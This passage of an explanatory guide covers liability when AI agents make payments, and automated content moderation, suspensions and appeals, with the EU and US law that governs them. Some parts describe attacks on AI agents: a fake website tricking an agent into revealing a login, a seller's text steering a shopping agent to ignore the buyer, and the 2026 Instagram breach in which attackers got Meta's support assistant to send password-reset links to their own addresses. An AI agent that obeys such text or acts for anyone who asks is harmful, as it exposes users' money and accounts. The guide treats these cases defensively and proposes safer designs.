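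The result may be different if a fake website tricks the agent into revealing the customer's login and a thief uses it to transfer money. The thief never had the customer's permission, so the transfer is probably unauthorised. The customer's loss is then limited to $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and generally to $500 after that. It can exceed $500 if they fail to report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. An attacker may therefore do the customer more harm by tricking the agent into sending the money than by stealing the login.

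Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but under its commentary the cap generally doesn't apply when a person the cardholder allowed to use the card exceeds that authority. The regulation also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't delivered as agreed. This may not help a user whose agent buys a plastic lamp they didn't want, because if the lamp matches its description, the seller has delivered what the agent ordered.

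Businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss even if it never authorised the order. It can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had trusted with its payments nor from anyone who got access through a source it controlled. That would be hard to prove if the order came from an AI agent to which the business had given its own login.

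Under Article 4A, a business is better protected if it gives its payment limit to the bank. To rely on the general rule, the bank must also have followed the customer's written instructions restricting payment orders. If a business tells its bank in writing to reject any payment above $500 from its agent, and the bank accepts that restriction but then pays $5,000, the business has a much better claim. Putting the same limit only in the agent's prompt would give the business no claim against the bank.

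In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the provider. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 have much the same rule. The provider must refund unauthorised payments quickly, and the customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK. But a customer who was grossly negligent with their login details can lose the whole amount, and a bank might argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent. In the US, Regulation E doesn't let a bank use a consumer's carelessness to increase their liability.

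The European rules on proof are better for customers. A provider's record that someone used the payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A signed AP2 mandate would be strong evidence, but a customer could still argue that the approval screen had shown something else.

Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. An agent's own mistake isn't fraud, so the customer who overpaid the wrong company couldn't claim under this rule. If a fraudster deceives the agent but never communicates with the customer, it is less clear whether the customer counts as a victim.

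Contracts may settle some of these questions before courts do. Business Today reports that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are changing their terms to clarify liability and restrict automated access, although a US bank can't use its terms to remove a consumer's rights under Regulation E. American Express, by contrast, told CBS News that a new service will protect eligible customers from charges caused by "AI agent error" when they buy through specified agents, whose identity the company verifies.

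That could cover the loss that Regulation Z probably leaves with the cardholder, depending largely on what counts as an error. The agent that bought the plastic lamp read the checkout page correctly, and the buyer approved the purchase, but the agent ignored the request for a metal shade because a seller had told it to.

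## Letting models remove content

Restoring a wrongly removed post, like lifting a wrongful suspension, can come too late. A notice about tonight's meeting is useless if it reappears next week. Large platforms also remove so many posts that even a small error rate affects millions of people.

### One post's path to removal

Suppose someone posts a photo of a pill bottle on a social network with the caption "message me, next-day delivery". Platforms don't publish their chains in full, but a typical one might work like this (the scores are invented):

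1. Software calculates a hash of the photo and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. It finds no match.
2. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort posts into categories, gives the post a score of 0.83 for drug sales.
3. A language model reads the caption, the photo and the network's drugs policy, and concludes that the post offers prescription medicine for sale.
4. A decision rule in ordinary code removes any post that scores above 0.80 if the language model agrees. It sends doubtful cases to a person.
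5. The removal program takes the post down and notifies the author.
6. The program adds an entry, often called a strike, to the author's record. Enough strikes can lead to a suspension.

Matching detects only material already on the list. The classifier can detect new posts, but it may confuse a drug advert with a pharmacist's warning about fake pills. The language model is more likely to tell them apart. If a person later restores the post, the strike must be removed too, or the author moves closer to a ban for a post that broke no rule.

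Detection has been largely automatic for years. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that AI flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook took down, before any person saw it. Removal is a separate step, and Facebook's owner, Meta, also paid moderators from firms such as Accenture to review and remove posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The EU's public database of moderation decisions has separate fields for automated detection and automated decisions, as *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) explains.

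The decision to remove content is becoming automatic as well. TikTok removes most offending videos without human review, and Meta is giving language models more of its reviewers' work. People still handle some steps. Snapchat reports that it uses no automation to review notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that EU regulators recognise as experts on illegal content.

### Why an accurate system removes harmless posts

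Suppose a social network receives 1,000,000 posts a day, and 1% of them break its rules. Its system removes 90% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the rest. (These figures are invented.) The system then removes 9,000 of the 10,000 posts that break the rules and 9,900 of the 990,000 allowed posts, so about 52% of the posts it removes broke no rule.

The system is still correct on 98.9% of all posts. A system that removed nothing would be correct on 99% of them, so accuracy is nearly useless here. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches, are more informative. Here, precision is 48% and recall is 90%.

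Real reports show the same problem. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 for its automated moderation in the EU, but a recall of only 0.52 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). Taken at face value, that recall means the automated moderation missed almost half of the violations. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for users' content and a recall of 0.15%, so low that YouTube may have been measuring something different.

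The network could require a higher score before it removes a post, or have someone check every flagged post. In the table, the higher threshold lowers recall to 70% and the share of harmless posts flagged to 0.1%. A good second check confirms 95% of the correct flags and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. A weak second check rejects only half of the wrong flags because it makes many of the same mistakes as the first system.

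| Set-up | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Violations left up | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 52% |
| Higher threshold | 7,000 | 990 | 3,000 | 12% |
| Good second check | 8,550 | 990 | 1,450 | 10% |
| Weak second check | 8,550 | 4,950 | 1,450 | 37% |

The good second check prevents as many wrongful removals as the higher threshold and leaves up about half as many violations. But people have to examine 18,900 posts a day, which takes about 158 hours at 30 seconds each. A second model would be cheaper, but it could turn out to be the weak check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

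Rare violations are even harder to moderate accurately. If only 0.1% of posts broke the rules, the original system would remove 900 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly. The network therefore needs to test each policy separately.

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the harms. If a wrongful removal does harm W and a missed violation does harm M, removing a post does less harm on average when the probability of a violation is above W ÷ (W + M). If leaving up an advert for fake medicine is nine times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold is 10%. If wrongly removing a joke is four times as bad as leaving up a rude one, the threshold is 80%. The rule needs accurate probabilities, and a classifier's score of 0.83 may not mean 83%. The network can check by measuring what share of posts with that score broke the rules.

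Meta made a change similar to raising the threshold in January 2025, when it decided to rely less on automated scanning and concentrate on serious violations such as terrorism and fraud. It took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the US while violations mostly remained as rare as before. The digital rights group SMEX objected that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Unless we also know how many violations Meta missed, the fall in mistakes doesn't show that its systems got better at telling good posts from bad ones.

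### How much removal is automatic

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must explain each restriction to the user in a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

That percentage is a poor guide to moderation on social media. A few marketplaces dominate the database, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a website that reanalyses the data.

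Platforms also label automation differently. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements from eight social networks for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their own transparency reports described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but reported making them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers considered implausible. If Meta relabelled its decisions, the 43% could rise without any change in how it moderates.

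TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's summary of TikTok's Digital Services Act report. For the previous half-year, TikTok reported that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. If that rate still applied, about 2.3 million of the automated removals in the first half of 2026 were wrong.

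Meta publishes a global precision figure that covers most of its enforcement, whether by software or by people. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta estimates precision by having people re-examine a sample of removed posts, and it acknowledges in *Precision* (2025) that these reviewers sometimes make mistakes too.

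In its 2025 result, Meta said that about one removal in ten was wrong, but that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second rate is much lower because most posts break no rule and stay up. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or roughly 570,000 a day across both.

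### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But people choose which decisions to appeal, so neither figure measures the error rate across all decisions.

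The invented network removed 18,900 posts, 9,900 of them wrongly. Suppose 1,000 people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and the network restores 800 of those posts. Another 500 appeals come from people who did break the rules, and 50 succeed. The network has then reversed 57% of appealed removals and 4.5% of all removals, although 52% of all removals were wrong. The 57% is close to the true error rate only by chance. If 3,000 more rule-breakers had appealed without success, the share of appeals that succeeded would have been 19%.

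A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent appeals body, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on in its first reporting period. In some of those cases, it ruled for the user because the platform hadn't sent it the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

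Reversals can still provide a minimum for the number of wrong removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) calculates that if a platform has reversed R removals, and a share ε of those reversals were mistaken, at least (1 − ε) × R removals were wrong. For the invented network, that is 800, or 4.2% of removals. This is far below the true 52%, but if the network had promised in advance to keep errors below 3%, it would be enough to show that the promise was broken. The reversals counted must be of removals in the group being measured, not just reversals from the same month.

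A low reversal count doesn't prove that a platform's decisions are accurate, because the platform can reduce the count by rejecting more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, present only theory and test no platform's data. They also point out that the DSA requires no target in advance and doesn't define "accuracy". A platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, which would rise if the platform rejected more appeals. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) had already warned that platforms might each choose their own test data and measures.

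### Meta's 2026 claim

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would introduce each system only after that system had consistently outperformed current methods. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts. Meta said that in early tests the AI had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

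Language models have taken over about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle at Meta, and the company plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of a Financial Times report. One insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the rollout lacked oversight. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) classed the switch to AI moderation as a hazard rather than an incident because the news reports described no actual harm.

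In July, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). Roberts added that older AI tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about, so those cases don't test the claim.

The claim depends on whether "mistakes" includes missed violations. Suppose human staff produced the invented network's results, with 9,900 wrongful removals and 1,000 missed violations. An AI that found 10% more violations would miss only 100. If missed violations count as mistakes, this alone cuts total mistakes by 8%, and the AI could reach a 13% cut with 5% fewer wrongful removals. If only wrongful removals count, the AI must make 13% fewer of them.

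To check the claim, an outsider would need:

- Separate counts of wrongful removals and missed violations, for the staff and for the AI.
- A random sample of posts that both had judged, including posts that neither had flagged. Without those, nobody can count the violations that both missed.
- Correct answers from experts who hadn't seen either judgement. Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so a test that used similar decisions as the answer key would reward the AI for copying people's mistakes.
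- The working conditions of the human staff. Beating a contractor who has ten seconds per post is easier than beating a specialist who has five minutes.
- The version of the model and its threshold. The Decoder reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, so results for one may not apply to the other.
- Results for each language and policy. If people are wrong on 10% of posts, a test needs about 7,900 posts for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13% improvement. It would need that many again for every language.

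Meta's published precision can't settle the question, because it combines decisions by people and software. Even a lower error rate might not mean fewer mistakes. If cheap AI leads Meta to make 15% more decisions, a 13% lower error rate leaves the number of mistakes about the same.

The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, have urged the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also welcome the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). EU law offers another way to check Meta's claim, by letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and requiring independent audits of those platforms every year. Until someone outside Meta has tested the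 claim, an operator shouldn't use the 13% figure to justify removing its own reviewers.

### The argument over automation

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) set out EFF's position. They expect platforms to keep using automated moderation, but want it to help human moderators rather than replace them. Their recommendations include having humans decide appeals, auditing regularly for bias, and not passing laws that force platforms to automate.

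Much of their concern is about language. EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. The leak predates Meta's current language models, so it can't show how well they work, but it shows why a good global average isn't enough. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but it doesn't say how accurate they are in each language.

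The first argument for automation is volume. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. If the total were 200 billion and a person spent ten seconds on each, reviewing them all would take about 1.1 million full-time reviewers. If software picked out 1% for people to judge, it would take about 11,000. Software therefore has to do the detection, but people could still make the final decisions, although that would be expensive.

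Speed is a stronger reason to automate the final decision when the harm is serious. Automatic matching can remove a known child abuse image at once, before more people can see and copy it while it waits for a reviewer. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's apps sent more than 2 million reports of shared child abuse images and videos to the US clearing house for such material, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

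Automation can spare people from looking at disturbing material all day, work that often pays little and badly harms their mental health. EFF accepts this benefit but notes that the people who train the models see similar material.

Fast removal also spreads mistakes quickly. Meta's report describes a bug that more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very short time that quarter. The case for automation is strongest for exact copies of known abuse images and much weaker for satire or news footage, where removal is less urgent and depends more on context.

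### Mass false reporting

Attackers can also use the chain to remove posts they dislike. Suppose a seller's rival gets 50 accounts to report a safe lamp as a fire hazard. If every report triggers a new check by a model that wrongly flags 1% of safe listings, and the model's answers vary independently, the chance that at least one check wrongly removes the lamp is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A model that tends to repeat its answers would be harder to exploit this way, but the marketplace can avoid most of the risk by checking each version of a listing only once for the same alleged problem.

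The number of reports can also mislead the decision model, just as repeated accusations in the seller notes can. Its input should therefore include the allegations in the reports but not the number of reports.

A sudden burst of reports can still be a good reason to review a listing sooner, because 50 honest buyers may have found the same dangerous wiring in a lamp. The marketplace can move the listing to the front of the queue and check whether those 50 accounts ever bought the lamp.

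Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that "adversarial attacks" can temporarily increase wrongful removals, but doesn't say how many come from coordinated reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. This does little against 50 accounts that each submit one false report, since none of them does so frequently.

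### Choices short of removal

The decision rule doesn't have to choose between removing a post and leaving it alone.

| Action | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced visibility | The post is borderline and does more harm if it spreads | The author may not notice and so can't object |
| Age restriction | The post is unsuitable mainly for children | Adults who can't or won't prove their age also lose access |
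| Temporary hold | The possible harm is serious and a person can check soon | A long queue turns the hold into a removal |

Meta hides some harmful content, such as bullying, from teenagers, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

A milder action than removal can still do serious harm if nobody tells the author about it. If a platform secretly reduces a seller's visibility, often called a shadow ban, the seller could lose most of their customers without receiving a decision they could challenge. Kieran Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* explains that the DSA requires platforms to give reasons for demoting or age-restricting content as well as for removing it.

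A temporary hold on the lamp with the suspected wiring fault stops sales at once and costs an honest seller little. If the listing brings in a hypothetical $40 a day, a four-hour hold costs the seller less than $7, while a wrongful removal that lasts three days costs $120.

The marketplace has to decide in advance what happens if the four hours pass and nobody has reviewed the listing. A suspected fire hazard should stay offline, while a listing with a possibly misleading photo should go back up. Either way, the seller shouldn't receive a strike until a person has confirmed the violation, because several unconfirmed holds could otherwise add up to a suspended account.

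## Suspending, restoring and recovering accounts

A strike does little harm when the chain adds it to a seller's record. But months later, when another strike takes the account over a limit and ends the seller's income, nobody may remember what the first one was for.

### How separate signals become a suspension

Meta can permanently disable an account for a single grave violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, or for accumulating too many strikes, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Severe strikes have a separate threshold. Strikes expire after a year.

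A strike limit counts old decisions, including the wrong ones. Suppose a platform bans accounts at five strikes, and 10% of strikes are independent mistakes (both figures are invented). About 41% of users who reach five strikes would then have at least one undeserved strike, without which they would still be under the limit. The platform can avoid many of these bans by rechecking the earlier strikes before the fifth takes effect.

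The marketplace's decision model also considers signs that aren't violations, such as a login from a new country, a new bank account and several late parcels. Suppose one seller in 1,000 is a fraudster, and each sign is ten times as common among fraudsters as among honest sellers (these numbers are also invented). If the signs are independent, a seller who shows all three has about a 50% chance of being a fraudster, because the odds rise from 1:999 to 1,000:999. But an honest seller who moves abroad will also log in from a new country, change banks and send parcels late. If the three signs always appear together, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance is about 1%. Asking the seller whether they have moved would probably help more than looking for a fourth sign.

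The same signs can also appear when a thief has taken over a seller's account. In 2025, Meta blocked six Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the US. A New York Times report, carried in Spanish by Infobae, says Meta accused her of sharing child exploitation material. Meta had warned her shortly before of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta. It later confirmed that hackers had taken over her account but said the block was right because the hackers had broken its child-safety rules.

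Suspending the account was defensible on that version of events, but Rodney got a ban and an accusation when she needed a recovery process. The marketplace's chain should have separate outcomes for "this seller broke the rules" and "someone else may be using this account".

### How one suspension spreads

Platforms often suspend a user's other accounts too, since a banned fraudster could otherwise continue the fraud from a second shop. In the case before the Oversight Board, Meta disabled other accounts linked to the same user, two of which had also posted about the journalist he was threatening. Some of Rodney's six accounts were personal, and others were for different businesses.

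Mistakes spread along the same links. Suppose the marketplace suspends 100 sellers, ten of them wrongly, and each has four linked accounts. Suppose also that 5% of the links are false, perhaps because two shops share a warehouse address. The ten mistakes then lead to 40 more wrongful suspensions. Of the 360 accounts linked to the other 90 sellers, 18 belong to unrelated people, which brings the total number of wrongful suspensions to 68.

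One commenter on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* objected that losing a Facebook account can also lock people out of other companies' services that they use Facebook to log in to. Some users told the Board that they had opened new accounts to get paid support, and that Meta had disabled those accounts for evading the original ban.

Code can limit this spread by recording which earlier suspension caused each new one. If a reviewer reverses the first suspension, all those that depend on it should end automatically, except any supported by separate evidence. For a linked account with no violation of its own, the marketplace could hold payouts for a day while someone checks the link.

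### The Meta bans of 2025 and 2026

Camille Hanson and her husband Calvin teach English online from Portugal, and had almost a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. They appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told them they couldn't request another review. It restored the accounts and apologised only after the New York Times asked about them.

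The newspaper asked Meta about five blocked accounts. Meta said that it had blocked two by mistake, including the Hansons', that hackers had taken over two others, and that it had blocked one for a legitimate reason. It restored both hacked accounts. These five cases can't show how common wrongful bans are, because the newspaper chose them while looking for mistakes.

Meta replied that its older AI tools had blocked all five. This explains the original decisions, but not why the Hansons' appeal also failed. Constantin calls that appeal automated and says Meta's March plans gave AI more power over appeals generally. However, Meta's announcement promised people a key role in appeals against disabled accounts.

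More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its suspensions better and have people review appeals. Infobae describes a petition, apparently the same one, by People Over Platforms, an advocacy group with an interest in the issue because it offers account-recovery services. The signatures show that many people are unhappy with the process, but not how many of the bans were wrong.

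| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Meta wrongly blocked the Hansons | Meta confirmed it |
| Hackers had taken over the JuneteenthNY account | Meta confirmed it |
| Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules | Meta told the Oversight Board |
| Meta bans many people for child exploitation material they never posted | Users allege it in comments to the Board |
| Meta rejects appeals without a person looking at them | Users allege it, and some say the rejection came within moments |

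In a decision published on 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's permanent ban of an account with more than 70,000 followers. It was the Board's first case about a permanent ban. The account had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta's internal experts decided on the ban after the journalist complained to employees she knew, so the case isn't an example of a wrongful ban by AI.

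The Board nevertheless criticised how Meta reached the decision. Meta had failed to review the threats promptly, which exposed the journalist to danger and gave the account holder less chance to change his behaviour. Its public pages contradicted each other on whether a 30-day restriction applied at five strikes or ten. Instagram also had no suitable penalty between a warning and a permanent ban. Its main intermediate penalty stops a user from broadcasting live, a feature open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had imposed that restriction on this account ten times, although the threats weren't in live broadcasts. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period instead.

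The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its requirements, most of them from users who disputed or didn't understand their own bans. It described the experiences of failed appeals as anecdotal, and its charter doesn't allow it to hear those users' cases. The Board offered principles for the whole industry but made no formal recommendations to Meta, because this case was a pilot.

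### Why an appeal to a similar model fails

One of those principles is that an appeal isn't effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. Similar models tend to make correlated errors, so if the first model misclassifies a thief's logins as the seller's, a similar model reviewing the appeal probably will too.

Suppose the marketplace has wrongly suspended 1,000 users, and 400 of them appeal (invented figures). A reviewer that overturns 30% of those suspensions restores 120 accounts, while one that overturns 80% restores 320. Even the better reviewer leaves 680 people suspended, 600 of whom never appealed.

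Allowing more appeals may not restore more accounts, because a model that receives the same evidence each time may repeat its answer. In that case, three attempts would restore the same 120 of the 400 accounts as one. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, three would restore about 263.

The share of suspensions that a reviewer overturns isn't enough to judge it by, either. Suppose 600 users whom the marketplace rightly suspended also appeal:

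| Reviewer | Wrongful suspensions overturned | Rightful suspensions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 120 of 400 | 18 of 600 |
| Careful person with new evidence | 320 of 400 | 30 of 600 |
| Person who accepts nearly every excuse | 320 of 400 | 480 of 600 |

The careful reviewer and the lenient one restore the same number of innocent users' accounts, but the lenient one also restores 480 accounts that should have stayed closed. To tell them apart, the marketplace needs to test its reviewers on appeals with known answers, as it does for the rest of the chain.

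A better appeal needs something that the first decision didn't have. For instance, the user could explain the new bank account, or the reviewer could see which device sent each message. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons and people to review borderline cases, particularly when one violation is enough for a ban. A model can still help by collecting records or quickly restoring accounts that were obviously suspended by mistake, but it shouldn't reject an appeal on its own.

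If a person spent twenty minutes on each of the 1,000 appeals in the table, the work would take about 333 hours. That much staff time is expensive, but a seller who loses $600 a day loses $4,200 while waiting a week for an answer.

### The Instagram recovery breach

The Hansons couldn't get back into their own accounts, but in the spring of 2026 Instagram's recovery system let people into accounts that belonged to someone else.

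404 Media's *Hackers simply asked Meta AI to give them access* reports that in March Meta put an AI support assistant that could reset passwords on all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Slow support was a problem, and Meta told the New York Times that its automated agents had helped 30% more users in the US and Canada recover hacked accounts in 2025.

The Instagram tool, High Touch Support, could email a password reset link to a locked-out user who asked for one. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system didn't properly check whether the address supplied by the requester matched the one on file, so it sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account. Attackers used the links to take over accounts including the Obama White House's and a senior US Space Force official's, and posted political messages from both.

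The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Both dates are uncertain. According to a security blog cited in The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, people were discussing the method on Telegram in late March, and Meta issued an emergency fix on 29 May, two days before the official discovery date.

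#### How many accounts

Meta reported in a Maine filing that 20,225 people were affected. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents that list roughly 34,000 affected accounts. Of those, attackers breached about 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

The two totals are compatible if about 14,000 accounts received a fraudulent reset but the attackers never got in. Meta's letter to Nebraska supports this reading. In it, Meta counts only users whose password was reset, whose account an intruder had probably entered, and who had no two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. Meta calls its state total of 37 an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of those resets. If Meta counted the same way nationally, 20,225 is also a maximum,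 although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 20,225.

#### Whether the AI was at fault

Meta says the AI tool "worked properly" and the bug was in a separate code path. A spokesman told the New York Times that internal back-end checks had failed, not the AI agent.

The Decoder reports the security blog's view that this was a textbook confused deputy attack, because the assistant used its authority for anyone who asked. The Decoder also calls the breach a prompt injection.

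Meta's explanation is consistent with the confused-deputy reading. If the program behind the assistant accepted any address, the model didn't have to misread anything, and an ordinary web form connected to the same program would have had the same flaw. "Prompt injection" is therefore a doubtful label, at least for the flaw Meta describes. But the explanation is a weak defence of the tool, because Meta chose to let an assistant that talks to strangers trigger password resets, and checking the requester's identity was part of that job whichever component did it. If an operator tests the model separately from the programs it calls, both could pass and the released system could still have this fault.

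A more reliable design would not let the assistant supply an address. The assistant would send a request such as `send_reset(account: 7731)`, and the reset program would look up the address on file. Then neither a stranger's persuasion nor a model's error could redirect the reset link. Changing the address on file would be a separate action that requires its own proof of ownership.

#### Whether two-factor authentication held

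Accounts protected by two-factor authentication received resets, but the attackers didn't get into them. Meta wrote in its letter that an intruder could log in after a reset only if the owner hadn't enabled two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attackers who released a video of the method also said it had failed against protected accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) carries a correction of 10 June to the same effect. The Decoder, however, reported that attackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely.

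The evidence therefore favours Meta on this point. The second factor worked because it was a separate check that the recovery system couldn't waive. The second factor might have given no protection if the assistant had also been able to switch it off for users who had lost their phones.

#### What Meta changed

Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity before they could log in. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. Among its other products, Meta paused only one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, according to internal documents cited by Isaac and Tan.

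Some victims told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a person. Meta's manual process took days, according to the blog cited by The Decoder, while thieves could resell a short username within minutes. The wrongly banned users had a similar complaint, although the system had been too strict with them.

### What EU law requires

Four articles of the Digital Services Act bear directly on account suspensions.

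| Article | Main requirement | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give the user clear and specific reasons no later than the start of the restriction | Applies only if the platform has the user's electronic contact details |
| 20 | Let users complain online, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision | Small companies are generally exempt |
| 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified outside dispute body | The body's decision isn't binding |
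| 23 | Suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning | Doesn't cover every breach of a platform's own rules |

Article 17 requires the platform's reasons to include the facts it relied on, the rule or law it applied, any use of automation in the decision, and how the user can challenge the decision. A notice that read "Our technology found that your account broke our rules" would disclose the automation but not the facts.

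Article 20 is the most important article for appeals. It requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means, so a model can't lawfully reject an appeal unsupervised. The text is less clear about how much the staff must do. An employee who approves 500 rejections an hour is technically involved, but it's hard to see how that satisfies the duty to handle complaints diligently.

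Meta told the Hansons they couldn't request another review, but because they live in the EU, that could be true only of Meta's own process. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body, usually free or for a small fee, and they can still go to court. If the body decides in the user's favor, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs.

Article 23 requires a platform to consider each case before suspending someone, including how many items were manifestly illegal, what share of the user's posts they made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. A large number of posts isn't enough by itself. Twenty illegal listings out of 25 are stronger evidence of misuse than 20 out of 50,000.

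All four articles concern information that users provide, such as posts and listings. If the marketplace suspends a seller for never sending parcels, it could argue that Articles 17 and 20 don't apply, since the problem is the seller's conduct. Using the same procedure for suspensions over content and over conduct avoids the argument and adds little work.

#### Decisions made only by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the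 decision.

Losing an account that provides someone's income can be significant enough for the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions to apply. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had made such decisions when it deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, finding that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a seller that trades as a limited company would have to rely on the Digital Services Act.

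In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. These changes would make automated suspensions easier to justify, but the right to human intervention would remain. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so an operator should check which text is in force. The UK has already replaced its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions but keeps the rights to be informed, to obtain human intervention and to challenge a decision.

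#### When a score is already a decision

A chain can split a decision so that no single step looks decisive, for example when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA for details, but it withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

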